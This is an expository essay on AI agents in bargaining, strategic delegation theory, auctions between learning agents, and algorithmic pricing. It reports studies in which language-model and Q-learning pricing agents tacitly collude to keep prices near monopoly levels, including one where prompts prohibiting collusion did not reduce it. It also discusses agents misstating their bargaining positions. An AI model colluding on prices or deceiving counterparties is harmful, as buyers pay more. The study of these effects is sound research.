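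Sellers used what they knew to please the buyer and asked for little in return. When the two sides wanted different models or interiors, for example, a seller who gave way got almost the same price as one who did not.

The buyer's improvement may not be a real gain either. Failed negotiations rose from 13 to 22 out of 100 when only the seller was informed, though that increase could be due to chance. The averages may cover only completed deals, as they do in a follow-up experiment in the same paper. If so, when we count each failure as zero, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56 and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31, so the value the seller lost would not have gone to the buyer.

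In the follow-up experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, this left contracts about as efficient as before, but the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The main results come from a single model, Qwen3-235B, and stronger models may make better use of what they know.

The final price of the car depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Opening offers may also explain part of stronger models' advantage in other negotiations. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Holding out also matters. GPT-5.2 sellers negotiated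 longer than GPT-5-mini sellers and made more profit. Neither tactic requires a deep understanding of the other side. An experiment that gave weak and strong models the same opening offer would show how much of the gap remains.

### Does it pay to be tough?

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may not substitute for using a better model. In Project Deal, such instructions had no significant effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave them did not pay less. However, participants chose their instructions but not their models, and a test with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect.

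Agents told to be hard and unsparing had a small advantage in Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on Anthropic's interest in negotiation norms. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their users had ranked lower, so that everyone would get one. Such a concession is worse for the agent's own user, but it can create value if another participant would otherwise have left without a book.

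In that market, the agents' bargaining style mattered less than how little they knew about their users, because bargaining hard for the wrong book doesn't help the user. Anthropic had participants rank ten books and checked the rankings against what their agents had inferred from a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that this lack of knowledge was the main reason the market fell short.

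The largest study of negotiating style, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025), ran a contest modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The study recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over the prices of a table and a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests), and an agent could score high on both.

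Warmer agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents took a larger share when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. In the formula at the start of this section, warmth raised $q$ and dominance raised $s$.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' price negotiations, dominant agents claimed more value than submissive ones, even counting the negotiations that failed. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, a press release about the study, emphasises the success of warm agents instead. The contest also scored agents on their counterparts' satisfaction, which gave participants a reason to write warm prompts. Participants wrote their own prompts, so warm agents may have succeeded because the people who chose warmth were better negotiators.

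The formula helps reconcile these results. An agent that takes 60% of the gain instead of 50% earns a fifth more from each deal, so it comes out ahead unless it loses more than a sixth of its deals. Tough bargaining is therefore profitable when agents nearly always agree, as copies of the same model did in 98.9% of Liang and Xu's negotiations. It can also be profitable when rejection is common. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares language models and 216 people with statistical programs customised for a bargaining game. The programs made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but still earned the most.

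Anthropic found in both of its experiments that the model mattered more than the instructions. That result depends on how much the tested models and instructions differed. Project Deal compared the company's most capable model with its smallest, while an aggressive instruction could be as brief as a request to negotiate hard and start low. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

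Instructions about terms can have much larger effects than instructions about tone. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience and told both agents both numbers. At 0.9, a deal one round later is worth 90% as much as the same deal now, and at 0.4 it is worth only 40%. When top models from different companies bargained, the buyer got 80.6% of the gain if its patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 46.1% if the numbers were reversed. This difference of about 35 percentage points is roughly twice the largest effect of swapping which company's model buys and which sells.

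In most real negotiations, the other side would have to guess how patient an agent is. The number that sets the agent's patience in its prompt also doesn't have to match what delay costs its owner, so a firm in a hurry can send an agent that bargains as if it could wait indefinitely.

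## When does it pay to give an agent a goal other than one's own?

Strategic delegation means giving an agent a goal different from one's own because of how rivals will respond to it. For example, a firm in a hurry might send a patient agent to negotiate. The agent will make some choices that look bad for its owner when considered alone, so the tactic is worthwhile only if the owner gains more from the rivals' response than it loses from those choices.

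The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer says $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

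Like the bet, an agent can commit a buyer to a maximum price. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. Schelling stressed that such instructions help only if the other side can see them and whoever gave them cannot easily change them. He also saw that if the seller has meanwhile committed just as firmly to accepting no less than $19,000, the sale will fail.

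*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) applied the argument to competition between firms. A company is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Once the company has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so the company expects no fight and enters. If the monopolist has delegated the response to managers who would fight anyway, the company stays out and the monopolist keeps its profits. A firm can therefore earn more if its managers do not aim to maximize profit.

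### An aggressive agent makes its rival retreat

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which goals the owners of competing firms would choose for their managers. Each owner cares only about profit but can reward the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

$$O = \alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{revenue}$$

If the firm sells $q$ units at price $p$ and each costs $c$ to make, this simplifies to $O = (p - \alpha c)\,q$. A manager with $\alpha$ below 1 therefore behaves as if each unit cost less than it does. The owner of an AI agent could get the same effect by giving the agent $\alpha c$ as the unit cost instead of $c$.

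Consider two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. The price falls by 1 for every unit that either firm adds, and the first unit would sell for 30 more than it costs to make. If the firms make $q_1$ and $q_2$, firm 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = (30 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1$$

An agent told to act as if unit cost were $d$ lower produces $q_1 = (30 + d - q_2)/2$. An honest agent, which pursues its owner's actual profit, has $d = 0$. When both agents are honest, each produces 10 units, the price is 10 above unit cost, and each firm earns 100.

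If firm 1's owner sets $d$ to 6, firm 1 makes 14 and firm 2 makes 8 in equilibrium. The price is then 8 above cost, so firm 1 earns 112 and firm 2 earns 64.

Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts its output. Firm 2's agent does this because each unit it sells is now less profitable. If firm 2 had kept making 10 units, the aggressive agent would have made 13, pushed the price down to 7 above cost, and earned its owner only 91.

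Firm 2's owner can do the same. With two aggressive agents, each firm produces 12 units, the price is only 6 above cost, and each firm earns 72.

| | Firm 2's agent is honest | Firm 2's agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's agent is honest | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Firm 1's agent is aggressive | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Aggression is the dominant choice for both owners, since 112 is more than 100 and 72 is more than 64. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two owners in the bicycle sale.

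Their customers benefit, however. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of total output, so it rises from 200 with honest agents to 288 with aggressive ones. The buyers' gain of 88 exceeds the firms' combined loss of 56, and total welfare rises from 400 to 432. The outcome with aggressive agents is therefore Pareto-dominated only if we leave out the buyers.

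If firm 2's owner understates cost by $d_2$, firm 1's owner does best to understate it by $(30 - d_2)/4$. Against an honest rival that is 7.5, which would earn firm 1 a profit of 112.5, slightly more than understating by 6 would. When both owners respond this way, each understates cost by 6.

Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion shrinks as the number of firms grows. In this example it falls to about 2.7 with ten firms and 0.3 with a hundred. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants an agent that shares its goal.

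### Price competition reverses the incentive

When firms choose output, a rival responds to a firm's higher output by producing less. When they sell similar products and choose prices, a rival responds to a price rise by raising its own price, and to a price cut by cutting its own, which hurts the firm that cut first. Each owner therefore wants an agent that rivals know is reluctant to cut prices, and Fershtman and Judd find that owners would penalise managers for sales.

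Suppose two firms would each sell 33 units if both priced at cost. A firm loses one unit of sales for every 1 it adds to its price and gains half a unit for every 1 its rival adds. If their agents maximize the firms' actual profits, each firm charges 22 above cost, sells 22 units and earns 484. In equilibrium, both owners tell their agents to act as if unit cost were 3 higher than it is. Each firm then charges 24 above true cost, sells 21 units and earns 504. Together, the firms gain 40 and their customers lose 86.

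Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same conclusion: strategic incentives move firms that choose quantities towards perfect competition and firms that choose prices towards collusion. Giving managers such incentives can therefore help or harm the public, depending on whether firms compete on quantity or price. The result for price-setting firms is the relevant one for sellers that set prices by algorithm.

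The reversal also depends on which goals an owner can set. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough control over their managers' goals, the outcome is the same whether the managers choose prices or quantities. With linear demand and constant unit costs, goals that combine the firm's own profit with its rival's are enough. Fershtman and Judd had left such goals out, partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, but a deployer could give an AI agent such a goal with one sentence in its prompt.

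There is little evidence that real owners behave this way. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a model of this type against data on executive pay, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions. Executive contracts also have to attract and motivate people, which may outweigh any strategic effect. An AI agent needs no salary, so its owner is freer to choose its goal for strategic reasons alone.

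### A secret goal does not scare anyone

In the output example, firm 2 cuts its output because its agent knows what firm 1's agent is trying to do. If firm 1's owner changes the agent's goal in secret, firm 2 still expects that agent to share its owner's goal, and makes 10 units. Firm 1's owner then earns 91 instead of 100.

Mutual aggression would not last if the agents' goals were hidden either. If each firm expects the other to make 12 units, an owner who secretly switches back to an agent that shares the owner's goal makes 9 units and earns 81 instead of 72. The only stable outcome with hidden goals is the original one, in which each firm makes 10 units.

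Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes, and so cannot serve as commitments, if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He added that these conditions typically fail. Terms that an owner adopts for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the agent, can then commit the agent as a side effect. Language models offer a rough parallel. Developers train them to be polite or cautious for reasons unrelated to any particular negotiation, and a rival who knows those habits can respond to them without seeing the prompt.

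Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, replied that the mere act of hiring an agent can convey information. In their example, one player proposes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

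Now suppose the responder can hire an agent under a contract that the proposer cannot see. A weak contract pays the agent for accepting any offer, and a tough one pays it for rejecting the low offer and accepting the high one. A proposer who meets an agent can infer that the contract is tough, because nobody would pay someone else to accept $1 on their behalf. The proposer therefore makes the high offer. This works only if the agent costs less than the $4 it wins and the responder cannot renegotiate the contract during the game.

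In another equilibrium, the proposer would assume that any agent has a weak contract, so the responder hires nobody. Koçkesen and Ok reject this equilibrium as unreasonable because it requires the proposer to expect a contract that no sensible responder would sign. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts.

This reply is less convincing for AI agents. People use them to save time, and an agent may cost only a few cents, so using one is weak evidence that it has tough instructions. The evidence would be stronger if the deployer had visibly paid extra for an agent with a reputation for refusing bad offers.

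### Do prompts and models count as commitments?

A prompt does poorly on both of Schelling's conditions, because the other side normally cannot see it and the owner can rewrite it in a minute. Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's patience for certain, but in an ordinary market an agent can claim that its owner forbids it to pay more than €120, and any other agent can make the same claim. Game theorists call such costless claims cheap talk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists agents that misstate their bargaining position among the risks of letting agents deal across organisations.

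With AI agents, a further condition is that the agent carries out the goal it was given. *Risks and Controls* describes a gap between specification and execution. A principal may commit to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it at runtime. The same applies to a commitment to hold out for a better price. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. A rival who could read the prompt might therefore still bet that the agent would give way.

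The choice of model can be a stronger commitment. A firm that has trained its own model or built its systems around one cannot replace it cheaply, and rivals may be able to learn from published tests how it tends to bargain. But the commitment can influence only a rival that knows which model it faces, and participants in Project Deal did not know this.

Project Deal already prevented owners from changing their agents' instructions once trading began. If a marketplace also displayed each agent's model and spending limit, and enforced the limit, a buyer's limit would be about as credible as Schelling's bet. Agents able to read each other's code could verify even more.

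Counterparties can also learn an agent's goal through repeated dealings. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, and justify this partly by arguing that contracts rarely change, so managers would learn them over time. A deployer whose agent makes thousands of similar deals could build a reputation in the same way, as long as counterparties can recognise the agent when they meet it again.

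Committing in advance can matter even if it doesn't affect rivals, because it also restrains the owner. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. Its explanation is that people who have fixed their agent's behaviour cannot change it when they react emotionally to what others do.

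### Lying to one's own learning agent

A rival's agent may respond to a goal it cannot see if it can learn from the results. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter private information, such as a production cost, into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other many times. Each agent minimises regret, meaning that in the long run it earns almost as much as it would have earned by always playing the best single action against what the others actually did.

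Let $\theta_i$ be user $i$'s true information and $r_i$ what the user reports. The agents choose their actions using the reports, but the user's payoff depends on the truth:

$$U_i(\theta_i; r_1, \ldots, r_n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\theta_i, a^t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $a^t$ is the combination of actions that the agents take in round $t$. If the agents randomise, the payoff is the expected value of this average. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' game manipulation-free if honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, for every user $i$ and every possible report $r_i$,

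$$U_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge U_i(\theta_i; r_i, \theta_{-i})$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for honest reports by all the other users.

Not every such game is manipulation-free, even though an agent with the correct information can optimise for its user. The agent only adapts to what its opponents do, whereas a user can also consider how the agent's behaviour will change what those opponents do.

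One of their examples is the output game above on a different scale. A user who understates production costs to their agent makes it produce more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. As before, one user gains if only that user lies, but both lose if both lie. The aggressive goal works as a commitment even if it is never announced, because the user leaves it in place while the rival's agent adapts to the resulting prices.

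When both users lie to their agents about their goals, they can end up better off, or no worse off, than if both had been honest. In one small game, a user whose agent has a dominant action misreports so that the agent mostly plays a different one. The other agent adapts in a way that benefits both users, and the first user's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3. In games of pure opposition, such as variants of matching pennies, each user could gain by lying alone, but when both lie in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

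### Honest and dishonest auctions

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan apply the model to repeated auctions such as those for online advertising. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly cannot do better than to bid what the item is worth to them, because the bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

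Learning agents undermine this property. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two agents whose users reported values of 1 and 0.5, using an algorithm that gradually favours bids that would have done well in earlier auctions. The agent with the higher value soon won every auction. The losing agent then earned zero whatever it bid, so it stopped learning, and its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

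This gives users a reason to exaggerate. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 loses every auction if the user reports honestly. If the user reports a value of 1 instead, the user wins every auction, pays about 0.27, and gains roughly 0.13 each time.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a person has reason to bid below the true value. Learning agents work out for themselves how far to lower their bids. The agent with the lower value ends up bidding close to that value, and the other bids about the same or slightly more. If a user with a value of 0.4 reported 1 against an agent with a value of about 0.5, the user would win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

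| | Person who bids directly | User who reports to a learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Bids the true value | Can gain by exaggerating |
| First-price auction | Bids below the true value | Does best to report the true value |

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents that rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse than others, and only if the bidding settles into a stable long-run pattern. They suspect that the second condition is unnecessary for the algorithm they simulated.

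In some auctions with first-price rules, users have reason to misreport their values to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan also study the sale of two advertising slots, one of which attracts half as many clicks as the other, to two users who value a click equally. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports about 54% of the true value. The auctioneer receives 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both report honestly. The users' game is a form of Chicken, in which each would prefer to be the one who exaggerates but both lose money if both do.

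*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) considers users who can authorise their agents to pay each other during play. The agents can then become highly collusive in both auction formats, leaving the seller with low revenue in first-price auctions between two bidders and close to none in second-price auctions. The advantage of the first-price format therefore depends on preventing agents from paying each other outside the auction.

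All these results concern simple learning algorithms that meet the same opponents over many rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan cite evidence that bids in large advertising auctions are broadly consistent with this kind of learning. An agent that negotiates the sale of one bicycle gives the other side's agent almost nothing to learn from, so a hidden goal is much less likely to influence that agent.

### Choosing preferences for a bargaining agent

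Hadfield and Koh call the choice of preferences for bargaining agents a preference selection game. A person usually wants a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are, but it is hard to find a human with exactly the right temperament. An AI agent's preferences are, in principle, much easier to adjust. Hadfield and Koh do not solve the game, but they warn that this flexibility could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys surplus.

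The bicycle sale, which creates a gain of €100, can show how this might happen. Each owner chooses either a flexible agent or a stubborn one that refuses to take less than €75 of the gain. Two flexible agents split the gain evenly. A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one accepts the remaining €25. Two stubborn agents never reach a deal, because their demands add up to €150.

If one owner is known to have a stubborn agent, the other does best with a flexible one, and no value is lost. But if each owner must choose without knowing the other's choice, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to pick a stubborn agent half the time. A quarter of the sales then fail, and each owner averages €37.50 instead of the €50 that two flexible agents would bring.

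More extreme preferences make the loss larger. If a stubborn agent insists on €90, the reward for being the only stubborn side is greater, so each owner picks such an agent 80% of the time. As a result, 64% of sales fail and each owner averages €18. As the demand approaches the full €100, almost all the surplus disappears.

A wider choice of preferences also makes better outcomes possible. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that games played through delegates can have a wide range of equilibria, and credits this result to Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991). In the bicycle sale, two agents that each insist on exactly €50 are in equilibrium, because an owner whose agent demanded more would lose the deal. But the owners have to arrive at compatible demands before they fix their agents' preferences, and each would rather have the agent that insists on €90.

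## How do pricing algorithms change what rivals earn?

A shop that uses pricing software picks a rule in advance, and the program applies it until someone changes it. The rule can commit the shop just as an agent with its own goal can. Because prices are public, rivals can learn how the program reacts by watching it, which gives the rule an advantage over a hidden prompt. Public prices also let economists study real markets, so pricing software offers better field evidence than negotiating agents do.

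### One fast firm and one slow firm

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models sellers that differ in how often they can change prices and in whether their software sets prices by a formula based on a rival's price.

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Firm 1's profit is

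$$\pi_1 = p_1(12 - 2p_1 + p_2)$$

and its best reply to a rival's price of $p_2$ is $3 + p_2/4$. If both firms set prices at the same time, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

Now suppose firm 2 buys software that always reacts to firm 1's price with the best reply, while firm 1 changes its price only once a week. Firm 1 can work out what the software will do, so its profit becomes

$$\pi_1 = p_1\left(12 - 2p_1 + 3 + \tfrac{p_1}{4}\right) = p_1(15 - 1.75p_1)$$

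This is highest when firm 1 charges about 4.29. The software responds with about 4.07. Firm 1 earns 32.1 and firm 2 earns 33.2.

Firm 1 would not have raised its price to 4.29 against a rival that stayed at 4, because its profit would have fallen to 31.8. The increase is profitable only because the rival's software responds with a smaller increase. Both firms earn more, though the fast one gains more, and buyers pay more for both products. The firms have not agreed on anything or threatened each other.

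If firm 1 buys equally fast software, and neither firm is committed to a formula, the advantage disappears. Both firms are again choosing prices at the same time, and each earns 32. The choice of speed is therefore a design game:

| | Firm 2 is slow | Firm 2 is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 is slow | 32, 32 | 32.1, 33.2 |
| Firm 1 is fast | 33.2, 32.1 | 32, 32 |

In both equilibria without randomisation, one firm is fast and the other slow. A firm would pay up to 1.15 for fast software if its rival were slow, but would turn it down even for free if its rival were fast. In Brown and MacKay's example, which uses different demand, a firm would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower than a fast rival.

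### Formulas on both sides

The outcome changes if both firms commit to pricing formulas. If each firm's software charges 2 plus 60% of the rival's price, both prices settle at 5 and each firm earns 35. That is close to the 36 each would earn if they jointly chose the most profitable price, 6.

Neither firm gains by leaving this arrangement. If its rival kept charging 5, a firm would do best to cut its price to 4.25 and earn 36.1. But the rival's software responds to that cut by charging 4.55, so the firm earns only 34.2.

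Brown and MacKay prove that simple formulas of this kind can support almost any combination of prices, including low ones. They expect high prices in practice, because prices below the usual competitive level require software that raises a firm's price when a rival cuts its own. In their simulations, firms that experimented with formulas and kept the profitable changes mostly ended up with higher prices. Their analysis excludes formulas that suddenly switch to a punishment price, so the result does not depend on the threats that cartels usually rely on.

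When rivals' pricing formulas are badly matched, their prices may never settle. Brown and MacKay mention a book on Amazon for which one seller charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of updates raised the book's price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

### How often online shops change their prices

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They do not say which retailer is which. Two of the five could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

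The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13% more often over the next three days than it did on average, and the second fastest did so 34% more often. These figures count price increases as well as cuts, so they do not show that the fast retailers were undercutting.

The retailer that updated its prices fastest also had the lowest prices. For identical products, the other hourly retailer charged about 7% more, the daily one 10% more, and the two weekly ones 28% and 33% more. This order fits the model, but the gaps are larger than in the worked example, where the slow firm charges 5% more than the fast one. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs were not the main reason for the gaps, but they acknowledge that the retailers may attract different customers.

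The 2021 draft of their paper estimates the effect of the software by fitting a model of demand to the retailers' prices and market shares. Since nobody observed these retailers without their software, the draft compares them with a simulated market in which all five set prices simultaneously. With the software, the average price is 5% higher than in the simulation, profits are 10% higher and consumer surplus is 4% lower.

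### German petrol stations

A study of German petrol stations comes closer to a before-and-after test. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no record of which ones had bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption by checking each station's prices for abrupt, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became available.

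Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that do not. For example, a station might buy it because competition in its area is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict whether its stations would adopt, since a decision for the whole brand depends less on conditions around any one station.

Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but not at stations without local competitors. This suggests that the increase did not come simply from better demand prediction, which should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. In a 2020 working-paper version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28% increase when both stations in a two-station market had adopted, and found no change when only one had. Because the 28% is a draft estimate,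 it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

At the petrol stations, margins rose only when both rivals had pricing software, whereas in the example with one fast firm, a single adopter raises both prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations' software may instead have colluded, or that both sides may have committed to formulas. The incentive to adopt may also differ, because in the model of speed a firm wants software that its rival lacks. However, a lone adopter among the petrol stations might still have increased its profits without higher margins, by selling more fuel or saving staff time.

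### How a program learns to keep prices high

The programs described so far follow rules that someone wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs could learn on their own to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, one of the algorithms in the repeated-games tournament described earlier.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is a record of recent prices. The score estimates total future profit, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

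$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit it brought, and $s'$ the situation that follows. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far one round can move the score, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profits. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random.

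The pricing programs did not communicate and started with no information about the market. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

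The worked example shows why punishment can keep prices high. If both firms charge 6, each earns 36 per round. A firm that cuts its price to 4.50 earns 40.5 for one round, a gain of 4.5. If both firms then charge 4 for two rounds, it earns 32 in each, losing 8 in total. The cut is worthwhile only if the firm cares much less about later rounds than about the current one.

### Is it collusion or bad learning?

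High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose quantities. Some of these programs had no memory of past actions and so could not punish rivals, yet they restricted output even more than the programs with memory. They had probably failed to learn their best strategy. Calvano and colleagues address this concern by examining how their own programs respond to a price cut, and they report that the programs' strategies are optimal or close to it.

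Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that programs may seem to collude because they explore too little. Hadfield and Koh recount that forcing the programs to explore more pushed prices towards the competitive level. For example, a program might try a low price a few times while its rival is charging even less. It then records a poor score for the low price and may rarely try it again, even after the rival raises its price.

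Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from punishment or from poor exploration, but the cause matters more to a firm choosing its software. If a rival's program has failed to discover that price cuts are profitable, a firm with a better program can undercut it and take its customers, so the high prices may not last once firms can replace their software.

The programs also learned slowly, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals would behave differently from the simulated ones.

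### Language models need no such training

A language model can start setting prices straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The agents could not communicate, and they were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate.

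Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought the two competing agents close to monopoly profits.

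The agents set their prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

When agents with different prompts competed, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. Earning more than the rival does not necessarily make its prompt the best response to the rival's prompt.

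In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Prices and profits were therefore still above competitive levels after two years of progress in language models.

*Institutional AI* (2026) replicates a different experiment, in which firms run by language models choose how much of two products to make and end up dividing the market between them. According to Lee's summary of the results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, and prompts that prohibited collusion did not reduce it.

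### The model that raises the price earns less than its rivals

Lee's own experiment measures how each seller's profit depends on its rivals' models. In each market, four firms set prices for 200 rounds. Each firm used the cheapest model from one of four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. In some markets all four firms used the same model, and in others two firms used one model and two used another. The table gives the average profit of the firms using the model in each row, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit.

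| | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72 | 88 | 59 | 52 |
| Claude | 95 | 79 | 27 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 87 | 39 | 24 | 26 |
| GPT | 17 | −32 | −48 | −15 |

DeepSeek firms earned 24 when they competed only with each other but 87 when they shared a market with Gemini. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and then lowered its price. After 30 rounds it had almost stopped reacting, and it answered only 22% of new undercuts with a price cut. DeepSeek ended up charging slightly less than Gemini (1.79 against 1.85) and earning more, like the fast firm in the worked example.

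Lee concludes that Gemini, the model that raises the price, earns the least of the three models that collude, but may still be the best one to choose. If two companies each pick a model for two of the four firms, Gemini is the best response to Claude, DeepSeek or GPT, even though Claude and DeepSeek both earn more than Gemini when they share a market with it. By keeping prices high, Gemini raises its own profit as well as its rivals'. The best response to Gemini is Claude, so in equilibrium one company chooses Gemini and the other chooses Claude. In that market, buyers were about as badly off as under a monopoly.

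A firm that controls only its own model faces a different choice, because its switch would leave three firms with one model and one with another. Lee did not test that mix. Results also varied widely across the 20 runs of each market. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two-model market was reliably more or less collusive than the average of its two single-model markets. Profit differences between models within a market were clearer.

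High prices did not always bring high profits. When all four firms used GPT, their average price gradually rose to 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left and the firms earned less than they would have by competing. Buyers were worse off too. The four models tested were small and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones.

### When is a high price illegal?

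Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, as Calvano and colleagues note. The fast and slow firms in the worked example have no such agreement, and neither do two Q-learning programs that learn to punish price cuts. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article MacKay co-wrote, argues that competition between algorithms can harm consumers even without collusion. A policy aimed only at collusion would not address that harm.

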